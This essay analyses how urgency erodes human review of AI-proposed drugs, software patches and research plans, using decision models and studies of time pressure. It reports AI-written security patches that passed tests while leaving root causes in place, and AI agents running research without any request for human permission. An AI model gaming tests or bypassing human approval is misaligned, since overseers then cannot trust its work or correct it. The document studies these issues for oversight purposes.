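# How the Cost of Delay Erodes Scrutiny of AI-Proposed Interventions

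## Scrutiny, delay and the kinds of proposal at issue

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. One AI program picked the protein that the drug blocks, and another designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company behind both programs, announced in July that it was starting a phase III trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. The company hopes for approval by September 2030, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years, so a typical patient diagnosed when the trial was announced will probably die before the drug goes on sale.

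That may be a strong case for going faster, but the best evidence so far comes from 71 patients over 12 weeks. Those who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL of forced vital capacity (the air a person can blow out after a full breath), while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. The trial had four groups, so this comparison is between two groups of about eighteen people. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity among the rare side effects, and twelve weeks is too short to learn how the drug affects the liver in the second year of treatment. Most drugs at this stage also fail. Only 25% to 30% of those that enter phase III move on, according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

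AI has made it faster to propose drugs, but checking them is about as slow as before. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took roughly 18 months to go from finding a target to naming a drug candidate. Insilico's chief executive told reporters that after that stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

The thought of patients dying in traffic may lead reviewers to check less, accept weaker evidence, or put the check off until after approval, perhaps more than the stakes justify. The same concern applies to any *AI-proposed intervention*, meaning an action that an AI system suggests and that people must approve before it takes effect. *Scrutiny* is the checking a proposal gets before anyone acts on it: the time spent, the evidence demanded and the readiness to say no. The *cost of delay* is what people lose by acting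 later than they could have, if the proposal works. That condition is the starting point for calculating when a shorter check is right.

### How to tell whether scrutiny has fallen

Time spent on review is the easiest aspect of scrutiny to measure, and researchers have mostly measured that. In *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) searched for empirical studies of what influences the FDA besides trial data and found fifteen, ten of which used speed as a primary outcome. But calendar time is a poor measure of attention, because reviews can get faster without becoming less thorough. One of the fifteen studies found that approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the agency added. Working time is a closer measure. Stenberg (2026), who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations,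 estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing one report of a security flaw takes hours to days.

The evidence demanded is easier to measure. The FDA has typically asked for at least two adequate and well-controlled studies, each convincing on its own, as *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence* explains. "Convincing" usually means a two-sided p-value below 0.05 with the effect in the right direction. An ineffective drug will reach that p-value by chance in 5% of trials, but half of those results point the wrong way, so it passes one trial 2.5% of the time. It passes two independent trials once in 1,600 (0.025 × 0.025). If one trial is enough, the figure rises to one in 40, even if a reviewer spends just as many hours on the file. These figures assume that the company submits every trial it runs.

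A rejection rate depends on the quality of the proposals as well as the reviewers' readiness to say no. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's maintainers rejected as vulnerabilities 19 of 34 published reports from a scanner run by the AI company Anthropic. The reviewers could have been strict or the reports weak, and telling which would require the *base rate*, the share of similar past proposals that turned out to work. A very low rejection rate is just as ambiguous. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about teams that report how much AI-written code has gone through human review, because the volume does not show whether the review changed any verdict. The FDA's rejection rate has also become harder to work out because the agency appears to have paused publication of its rejection letters,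 according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

That leaves failures found after approval, such as drug withdrawals, new safety warnings, or bugs in released code. These are closest to what people care about, but they appear late and need careful interpretation. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes an argument by Carpenter and Ting that a withdrawal is not necessarily a regulator's error, since some harms are undetectable at the time of approval. Counting these failures also leaves out the harm from rejecting good proposals, so a regulator that approved nothing would have a perfect record.

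### Two errors, one of them hard to see

A reviewer can make a *false approval*, accepting a proposal that does not work or does harm, or a *false rejection*, turning down or delaying a proposal that would have worked. Statisticians speak of type I and type II errors, but writers on drug policy do not always agree which is which (a column in The Daily Signal swaps them), so the plain names are safer. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* points out that a better drug can fail to get approval simply because its data are still immature, which is why delay counts as a false rejection. The wait until 2030 for rentosertib is a four-year false rejection if the drug works and the correct decision if it does not, and nobody will know which before the results arrive, in late 2029 at the earliest.

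The public is much more likely to notice harm from an approved drug than harm from a delayed one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, describes a hypothetical child who falls ill from a newly approved drug. Reporters film the hospital bed and interview the parents. The parents of a child who dies because a drug has not been approved may never learn that it existed. The page quotes Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994 and led the team reviewing recombinant human insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign: "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Congress seems to have had the same bias. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes the former FDA commissioner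 Alexander Schmidt, who could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, but said that hearings criticising approvals were too many to count.

This is the basis of the old complaint that drug regulators are too slow. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says that the victims of delay lie in "an invisible graveyard". CEI's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* tries to count some of them. The FDA took over three years to approve interleukin-2 for advanced kidney cancer, by which time nine European countries already had it. The drug killed about 5% of those who took it and gave 15% to 20% a remission of at least six months. CEI guesses that it might have helped 10% of the people who died of the disease, and concludes that the delay might have contributed to over 3,000 deaths. That estimate is weak, because a six-month remission is much less than a life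 saved. But the logic behind the complaint is sound. If faster approval causes hundreds of deaths from bad drugs but prevents thousands from delay, patients are better off, and a reviewer who considers only the hundreds will reach the wrong conclusion.

It is less clear whether the FDA still leans towards caution. Schmidt and Miller were describing the 1970s and 1980s. One study reviewed by Forrest and colleagues found that, from 2010 to 2015, 81% of the agency's disagreements with its outside advisers were refusals of products that the advisers had supported. Another found that, from 2010 to 2021, the agency approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended, particularly after they had voted no. Critics have also said that the FDA asked for too little evidence in two recent cases, when it approved eteplirsen, for a muscle-wasting disease, and aducanumab, for Alzheimer's, against the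 advice of its committees.

The victims of delay do not always stay invisible. AIDS patients, for example, organised and made themselves heard. A 2002 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, also in Forrest and colleagues' review, linked media coverage and wealthy advocacy groups to faster reviews, which it attributed to the political "waiting costs" they impose on the agency. A single patient can also make a reviewer feel more urgency. After losing his wife to cancer, Richard Pazdur, the FDA's cancer chief, said, "I have a much greater sense of urgency these days", in a New York Times interview quoted by Econlib (2016). So the pressure on a reviewer seems to depend on how visible the cost of delay is, and may have little to do with its size.

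Pressure does not decide every case, either. Gardner (2026) reports in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* that the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a closely watched lung cancer drug, in November 2026 because it had not initially extended survival.

### What urgency can do to a check

Urgency can shorten the check, lower the standard of evidence, or move the check to after approval. People often call all three "cutting corners", but the case of rentosertib shows how different they are.

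- **Shortening the check.** Insilico plans to apply in March 2030 and hopes for an answer by September. If the reviewers took two months instead of six, patients would gain four months out of a wait of about fifty.
- **Lowering the standard.** A regulator could accept the 71-patient trial as sufficient. That would save about four years, and nobody would ever run the larger test unless someone asked for it. Emergency use authorization, which lets Americans use unapproved products in a declared emergency, lowers the standard in this way.
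- **Moving the check.** Patients could buy the drug now while the 320-patient trial goes on. That also saves about four years, but only works as a check if patients still enrol and somebody acts on a bad result. Accelerated approval of drugs in the United States has this form.

Most of the delay in this case comes from gathering evidence, and very little from reading it. Anyone who wants to save a lot of time will therefore tend to change the standard or the timing, even though the length of the review gets much of the attention. The FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, for example, promised reviews in one to two months. Peter Stein, former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report from a society of regulatory professionals. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National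 Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the agency awarded 22 vouchers but none since its commissioner left in May 2026, though the health department maintains that the pilot is still running.

The remedies also differ, since extra staff can make up for a short deadline but not for a trial that was too small.

### Which AI proposals

*Treatments and molecules*, such as rentosertib, are the clearest kind of proposal. No AI-discovered drug has full FDA approval yet. Zasocitinib is the closest, with a decision due in early 2027, although AIAIAI.FYI notes that people dispute how much AI contributed to its discovery.

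*Software changes* are far more numerous, and delay is most obviously harmful for security fixes. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws that its AI models had found in 680 open-source projects, and knew of 629 that had been patched. VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to triage, report and patch flaws. Attackers can use AI too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to patch. However, of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, it knows of only two that attackers have exploited.

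Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, give busy maintainers a reason to check AI-written fixes carefully. In work that began in May 2026, they asked two leading models of the time to patch six serious real-world flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw fully without changing the rest of the program's behaviour. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. A reviewer in a hurry would probably approve a patch like that.

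Human approval is already disappearing for *research plans*. In each of five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents chose their own question and wrote a paper, working for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before the first draft. The logs contain no research advice or requests for permission, and the human only set the API key and opened the terminal. An AI did the reviewing. This arrangement is reasonable when a bad plan wastes a day of computing, but it would be much less reasonable if the plan committed a laboratory's budget or involved patients.

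### Why so much of the evidence comes from medicine

Drug regulators record their decisions, work to publicly known deadlines, and approve products whose later harms are also recorded. This allowed Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, to compare the later safety records of drugs approved just before a deadline with those of other drugs approved since 1950. Research on AI review has little comparable evidence. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing an AI's suggestions hold for people overseeing its autonomous actions, although many assume they do. Even the medical evidence is more limited than its reputation suggests, since more than half of the fifteen studies in Forrest and colleagues' review come from two research programmes.

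The comparison is weak in some important ways. The FDA applies a legal standard, while a volunteer who maintains software decides alone what counts as good enough. The FDA also has trained reviewers, though fewer than it had. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short-handed after a mass exodus last year. And the FDA can follow a drug for years, whereas a software team may have moved on to the next thousand changes by the end of the week. These differences suggest that urgency would damage the review of AI proposals more than the review of drugs. However, a maintainer can often reverse a bad software change within minutes, and can therefore tolerate some false approvals that a drug regulator cannot.

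## When the cost of waiting justifies a shorter check

How many false approvals a reviewer should tolerate depends on how much harm those approvals do and how much people lose while the reviewer tries to catch them. We can compare the two with a small model.

Suppose a proposal works with probability p. If it works, acting on it brings a benefit B. If it does not, acting on it does harm H. Acting now is then worth, on average:

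pB − (1 − p)H

Rejecting the proposal is worth zero. The reviewer can also check first, which takes t weeks, and each of those weeks costs d if the proposal works. The check passes a working proposal with probability s and a bad one with probability f. Checking first is worth:

ps(B − dt) − (1 − p)fH

The first term is the benefit from good proposals that pass, less what the wait costs. The second is the harm from bad proposals that pass anyway. It follows that checking beats acting now when:

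(1 − p)(1 − f)H > p(1 − s)B + psdt

The left side is the harm that the check prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when the check rejects good proposals, plus the benefit lost while good proposals wait.

In a hypothetical outbreak, a new drug has a 30% chance of working. Using it at once would save 1,000 lives if it works, but its side effects will kill 300 people if it doesn't. A ten-week trial would pass 95% of working drugs and 10% of bad ones, and each week of waiting would mean 20 more deaths if the drug works. Using the drug immediately saves 300 − 210 = 90 lives on average, while running the trial first saves 228 − 21 = 207. The trial therefore saves 117 more lives on average, even though people may die waiting for the drug. Trials of up to about 30 weeks would still save more lives than immediate approval.

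The answer changes a lot with p:

| Chance that the drug works | Act now | Check for ten weeks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −261 | −6 | Reject |
| 10% | −170 | 49 | Check |
| 30% | 90 | 207 | Check |
| 50% | 350 | 365 | Check, narrowly |
| 80% | 740 | 602 | Act now |

When p is below about 23%, which is H/(B + H), acting now does more harm than good, so checking should be compared with rejecting. With these numbers, the trial is the best choice when p is between about 4% and 53%. At 80%, the trial loses more lives than it saves. Even a trial that took no time would save only 14 more lives than immediate approval, because the lives lost by rejecting good drugs would nearly equal those saved by catching bad ones, so a trial longer than a week is not worth running at that probability.

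### The delay costs nothing if the proposal does not work

People who argue for speed usually quote d: "every week we wait, 20 people die." But if the drug does not work, those 20 people die whether or not anyone approves it. The true cost of delay is the quoted cost times the probability that the proposal works, which here is 20 × 0.3, or six lives a week. (The formula gives 5.7, because delay costs nothing extra for the 5% of working drugs that the trial rejects.)

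Missing this can reverse the decision. Before counting delay, the trial is worth 174 lives more than acting now. Someone who counts the full 20 lives lost for each week of delay will put the loss over ten weeks at 200 lives and skip the trial, but the actual loss is 57.

The mistake gets worse as proposals get less likely to work. At p = 0.1, the quoted cost is ten times the true one. Between 25% and 30% of drugs move on from phase III. If that is a rough guide to p, the quoted cost of delay for a drug entering that phase is three to four times the true one. The same mistake applies to security patches. A week's delay leaves users exposed to attack, but a patch ends the exposure only if it fixes the flaw, and AI-written patches often failed to do so in tests by Mierczuk and colleagues.

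A lot of disagreement about urgency is therefore disagreement about p. A company that gives its own drug an 80% chance and a reviewer who starts from a base rate of 30% can agree on every other number, do the arithmetic correctly, and still reach opposite conclusions. The base rate is usually the better starting point because the proposer has an interest in a high p, and a very large promised benefit may be another reason to lower p.

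### When to stop checking

So far the check has had a fixed length, but evidence often arrives bit by bit, and a reviewer can stop once there is enough. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) shows how to do this without making more errors.

After each result, the reviewer calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are if the treatment works than if it does not. The reviewer approves the treatment if the ratio rises above an upper limit, rejects it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise continues the test. Limits of 19 and 1/19 keep the rates of false approvals and false rejections at about 5% each.

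Suppose 60% of patients survive with a working treatment and 40% with a useless one. Each survivor multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each death multiplies it by two-thirds, so the test ends when survivors outnumber deaths by eight or deaths outnumber survivors by eight. This takes 37 patients on average. A trial with a size fixed in advance would need about 65 patients to hold the errors to 5%.

*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no other test with error rates as low as this one's needs fewer observations on average, whether or not the treatment works. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculated how much smaller the average sample is than in a fixed-size test, in an idealised case where evidence arrives continuously. If both error rates are 5%, the reduction is 51%. It is always between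 36% and 75% when the two rates are equal, though even 70% requires an error rate of about two in ten million. When the rates are very small and very unequal, the reduction can be close to zero. Drug trials use less extreme rates. With 2.5% false approvals and 10% false rejections, the paper's formulas give a reduction of about 43% if the drug works and 59% if it does not.

These savings are in observations, and saving observations does not always save time. In the year-long rentosertib trial, for example, stopping early saves little if all the patients enrol before the first of them finishes. Sequential testing helps most when results come quickly, as they do with automated tests of software or with a fast-moving disease. During the west African Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, most of the planned trials failed to reach a conclusion before the epidemic ended. *Performance of different clinical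 trial designs to evaluate treatments during an epidemic* (Brueckner, Titman and colleagues, 2018) compared possible designs using patient data from that outbreak, with death within 14 days as the outcome. Designs with frequent analyses and the option to stop early did better than designs with a single analysis at the end.

Stopping early in this way doesn't lower the standard, because Wald's limits already account for repeated looks. By contrast, a reviewer who keeps checking an ordinary p-value and stops the first time it falls below 0.05 will approve ineffective drugs more than 5% of the time, because each look adds another chance of a false positive.

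### Actions that nobody can undo

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found a reason to wait that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a tract of land that someone can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent. Land left alone this year can still become a building site next year, by which time the owner may know more about what it is worth. Leaving it alone therefore has an additional value, the *option value*. This is the expected value of choosing after learning, minus the value of the best choice available now:

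E[max(act, do not act)] − max(E[act], E[do not act])

Here E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The difference is never negative, because someone who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made without the new information.

In the outbreak example, a reviewer who knew whether the drug worked would use it only if it did, saving an average of 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 lives. Using the drug without knowing saves an average of 90. The option value is the difference, 210 lives, which equals the expected harm from using a bad drug. A real trial is sometimes wrong, so it gains only 174 of those 210 lives, and ten weeks of delay reduce that gain by 57.

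Now suppose that doctors would spot a bad drug early and stop using it after 30 deaths instead of 300. Acting now saves 279 lives and checking first saves 226, so acting now is better. The drug is just as likely to work and patients are dying just as fast, but doctors would reverse a mistake before it did as much harm. The ten-week trial is worth running only if a false approval would kill more than about 114 people. The same reasoning supports letting a maintainer merge a change that takes minutes to undo, but not a change that deletes users' data.

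However, option value is a reason to delay only if somebody learns from the wait, as both Fisher and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* point out. As many people die while an application sits unread for ten weeks as during ten weeks of testing, but the unread application produces no evidence. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that the original argument assumes information will arrive whether or not anyone acts. Some information arrives only if someone acts. A trial of 320 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000, however long the regulator waits, and a cautious first release may be the only way to find it.

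Waiting can also do permanent damage. In the OECD chapter's example, postponing climate policy avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Patients who die before a drug arrives are an even clearer case. The model already includes these deaths in d, so a reviewer who considers the irreversibility of a bad approval should also consider that of a late one. The economist Ben Bernanke stated the resulting rule in terms of investment. An irreversible commitment is justified only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

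### How strict should a drug trial be?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which trial design would do the least total harm to patients for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States, counting harm from false approvals, false rejections and delay. For pancreatic cancer, they put the best threshold for false approvals at 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times looser than the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than usual.

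The working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measures harm per patient on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug causes a harm of 0.07 for every disease, a figure based on national data about the adverse effects of medical treatment. The harm of rejecting a working drug equals the severity of the disease. A larger trial delays the drug for everybody, so each patient added to each arm adds harm equal to 0.004% of the total harm of a false rejection. The paper assumes, before the trial, that every drug has a 50% chance of working.

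| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

A conventional trial with a 2.5% threshold and a 90% chance of detecting a working drug would need 1,345 patients per arm. The best pancreatic cancer trial is only about a quarter smaller, but its threshold is eleven times looser. Most of the loosening comes from the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. If missing a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one, it makes sense to approve any drug that still has more than about a 9% chance of working after the trial. This cutoff is H/(B + H) again, with H = 0.07 and B = 0.71. For prostate cancer,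 the cutoff is nearly 60%.

The direction of this result seems right, but the 27.9% should not be taken literally, because it depends heavily on the assumed 50% starting chance that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that a 60% chance would raise the threshold to 51.2%, so the trial would pass more than half of all useless drugs. They do not report results for a chance below 50%, which the base rate suggests is more realistic. With a 30% chance, their formulas give a threshold of about 11% and a trial of about 1,420 patients per arm. That threshold is still much looser than 2.5%, but the trial is larger than the conventional one. The 0.07 is also an average over all medical treatment, and a toxic cancer drug could easily do more harm than that.

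Another problem is that a looser threshold changes which drugs companies submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does. Such a company will pay to test a drug it believes to be useless if the revenue times the chance of a lucky pass exceeds the cost of the trials, which the paper puts at $50 million. When a useless drug has a one in 1,600 chance of passing, testing it is worthwhile only if it would earn more than $80 billion. At a threshold of 27.9%, that figure falls to about $180 million, or about $720 million with the $200 million trial cost in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024). Companies have reputations to protect, so not all of them would do this, but some would, and p would fall. The case for loosening is better for less lucrative drugs,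 and the 2024 paper suggests that the FDA consider a looser threshold for them.

### Thresholds in an epidemic

In an epidemic, the cost of delay changes from week to week. *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks* (Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to cover this, using early estimates for COVID-19. It also replaces the 50% starting chance of success with historical rates, 23% for treatments and 40% for vaccines. In its model, approving a useless product does harm because people who wrongly feel safe stop taking precautions.

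If each infected person infects two others and 0.1% of the population is infected when the trial begins, the best threshold is 7.1% for a treatment and 13.6% for a vaccine. If only 0.01% is infected, the figures drop to 1.2% and 2.3%. The disease is equally deadly in both cases, but with fewer people infected, researchers have more time to run a proper trial before most of the infections happen, and a false sense of safety could hurt more people. Knowing that there is an emergency is therefore not enough to decide how far to loosen the threshold, since the same emergency can require a stricter standard in one month and a looser one a few weeks later.

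Chaudhuri and colleagues also simulated sequential trials, which can stop early. In the first scenario, the fixed trial needs 242 patients per arm. The sequential trial needs an average of 148 if the treatment works and 135 if it does not, and it produces slightly fewer false approvals (5.8%). When the disease spreads twice as fast, the best fixed trial shrinks to 158 patients per arm, but only by letting the threshold rise to 17.3%. A better design can save about as much time as a much weaker standard, so it makes sense to try the design first.

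They accept that looser thresholds would let through more bad products, and that regulators find it hard to withdraw approved products. They propose a temporary licence that expires after a year or two unless the evidence supports full approval. This lowers H in the model by making a mistaken approval easier to undo.

### Justified loosening and erosion

It is rational to loosen scrutiny somewhat when a decision is urgent, and a reviewer who never adjusts for the harm delay causes will get people killed. *Erosion* means loosening scrutiny more than the calculation supports.

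Suppose the reviewers of the outbreak drug cut the trial from ten weeks to five, which saves 28.5 lives on average. A shorter trial will probably let more bad drugs through, and each ten-point rise in the false approval rate, f, loses 21 lives. If f rises from 10% to 20%, the shorter trial still saves 7.5 lives overall. If f rises to 40%, it saves 28.5 lives but loses 63. The break-even point is an f of about 24%, assuming that the trial still passes 95% of working drugs. If the cost of delay doubled to 40 lives a week, the break-even point would rise to about 37%. Accepting a false approval rate of 30% would then be good judgement, whereas at 20 lives a week it would be erosion of scrutiny.

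Erosion can matter without being extreme, and it can be hard to notice. The five-week trial that passes 40% of bad drugs still saves 172 lives, compared with 90 if the trial is skipped. Anyone who compares it only with having no trial will conclude that it works well.

In practice, nobody knows these numbers exactly, and a motivated person can usually find a p that gives the answer they want. But the model still limits what urgency can justify. A higher cost of delay justifies giving up some accuracy to save time. It doesn't justify a weaker check that takes just as long, or skipping a test that could run while the reviewers are busy with something else. It also doesn't make the proposal more likely to work. A reviewer who becomes more confident in a drug because patients are dying has raised p without new evidence, and will approve too many proposals even if the review is no shorter.

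## How time pressure changes one reviewer's judgement

People usually make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reviews an experiment in which people matched photographs of faces, as passport officers do. Those who saw the faces for a fifth of a second were right about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. With two seconds they scored nearly 90%, and removing the limit made little further difference. In another experiment, people did worse with two seconds than with 30, even if they were professional facial examiners. How much a time limit harms a judgement, if at all, therefore depends on what the reviewer would have learned in the lost time.

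### Stopping sooner

The usual model of this trade-off is the *drift-diffusion model*, which is closely related to Wald's sequential test. As a person chooses between two answers, such as approve and reject, each new piece of evidence moves a running total towards one or the other, with some random noise. The person decides when the total reaches a threshold on either side, and urgency lowers the thresholds. The *drift* is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer, so it is higher for easy cases.

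In the earlier example of a sequential test, stopping at a lead of eight for either survivors or deaths took 37 patients on average and gave the wrong answer about 4% of the time. If the reviewer stops at a lead of four instead, the test takes about 13 patients but is wrong about 16% of the time. The reviewer reads each result as carefully as before but needs fewer of them to decide.

Advice can change where the total starts. Suppose an AI recommends the treatment, and the reviewer starts with a lead of two in favour of approval. If the threshold is eight, this raises the chance of approving a useless treatment from 4% to 9%. If the threshold is four, the chance rises from 16% to 42%, because the lead now covers half the distance. The reviewer trusts the AI equally in both cases. The lead can still be reasonable, because it also makes the reviewer less likely to reject a treatment that works.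 A lead of two is about right if 69% of the treatments that the AI recommends work.

Van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, fitted the drift-diffusion model to the choices of 74 people who judged patterns resembling QR codes. Each person had either a human or an AI adviser, whose advice was right 60% or 80% of the time. The advice mainly shifted the model's starting point. With enough time, people leaned away from the AI that was right 60% of the time, even though its advice was better than chance. Time pressure reduced this aversion, but it did not make people rely more on the AI that was right 80% of the time. With human advisers, time pressure made people agree more often when the advice was highly accurate.

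People may also set a higher threshold when the adviser is an AI. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants looking for fractures in X-rays took longer over advice supposedly from an algorithm, even compared with advice supposedly from expert radiologists. In the model, higher thresholds explained the extra time.

### Looking at less

A reviewer in a hurry may overlook some of a proposal's many parts. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reviews research which found that the stress of time pressure narrows people's attention and leads them to use fewer of the available pieces of information, which psychologists call *cues*.

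Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, covered X-ray images and had participants uncover them with a mouse, which recorded how much they looked at before deciding. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, later found that people searched less when they were short of time and also when they had an automated aid, which they followed without checking it thoroughly. Time pressure did not make their results worse because the aid was highly reliable.

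Skipping cues is more dangerous when the ones that are easy to check are misleading, as with the AI-written security patches that passed their tests without fixing the root cause.

### How far advice moves a judgement

Researchers often measure reliance on advice by its *weight*:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a reviewer thinks a drug has a 30% chance of working, learns that an AI estimates 70%, and settles on 40%. The reviewer has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignores the advice, 1 if they adopt it completely, and negative if they move away from it.

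*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, and cites a weight of 0.54 for general practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk. A weight of about 0.5 is usually sensible when the adviser is independent and about as good as the person being advised. Most people therefore seem to take too little advice, and a reviewer who relies more on an AI under time pressure may be correcting a mistake. Whether the extra reliance does harm depends on how good the advice is.

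### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others.

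On average, the AI helped. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, these figures fell to 11.7 and 12.2. The experts did better with the AI and a ten-second limit than they did alone with no limit. However, the AI round always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The average doesn't show how often experts gave up a correct judgement to agree with the AI, which is more worrying. A laboratory needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can affect a patient's treatment. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, the expert switched sides to agree with it. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times, or in about 7% of all consultations. The rate of introduced mistakes must be higher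 among the cases where the AI was wrong, since the 560 include many where it was right.

Time pressure did not change that rate, with 19 cases out of 280 in each condition. The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown (27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without it), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI. On a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, their reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). This variant ignores the direction in which people move, so an expert who gives a less consistent answer in a hurry can appear to rely more on the AI. However, a separate regression that accounts for direction found a similar shift, with the influence of the AI's estimate rising from 0.41 to 0.48 and that of the expert's own earlier estimate falling from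 0.57 to 0.50. The shift may have been reasonable, because the earlier estimate was also a ten-second judgement and so deserved less confidence.

Experts' reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up the study's four bands of experience, about as much as the countdown raised it.

### Puzzles and essays

The effect can be larger among people with no special training. In two experiments, Swaroop and colleagues asked online participants to use logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one that still worked 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong AI advice that the person could have caught, measured here as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people adopted.

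In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with clocks on the screen in two of them. When the AI's advice came before people answered, overreliance was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance. But people who had worked with clocks kept hurrying after the clocks disappeared, which made the comparison unreliable. The second experiment therefore put 316 people into separate groups for 20 minutes. Some people had no AI, some saw its advice immediately, and some had to answer before seeing it. (A fourth arrangement mixed these together.)

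| | No AI | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without clocks | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Score with clocks | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle without clocks | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle with clocks | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Overreliance without clocks | – | 41% | 36% |
| Overreliance with clocks | – | 59% | 44% |

Time pressure raised overreliance sharply when people saw the advice first, but only slightly when they had to answer before seeing it, so delaying the advice is a possible remedy. Yet time pressure lowered the scores of people with AI help by only three points, compared with 15 points for people working alone. Accepting more bad advice had little effect on their scores because most of the advice was good and an inferior medicine still earned half marks. Accepting more bad advice along with the good would be much worse if a false approval did far more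 harm than a correct approval did good.

The inferior medicines were also easy to accept because a quick check would confirm that they worked, while finding out that a better medicine existed took longer. In practice, a patch that closes one route of attack but leaves others open would be easy to accept for the same reason.

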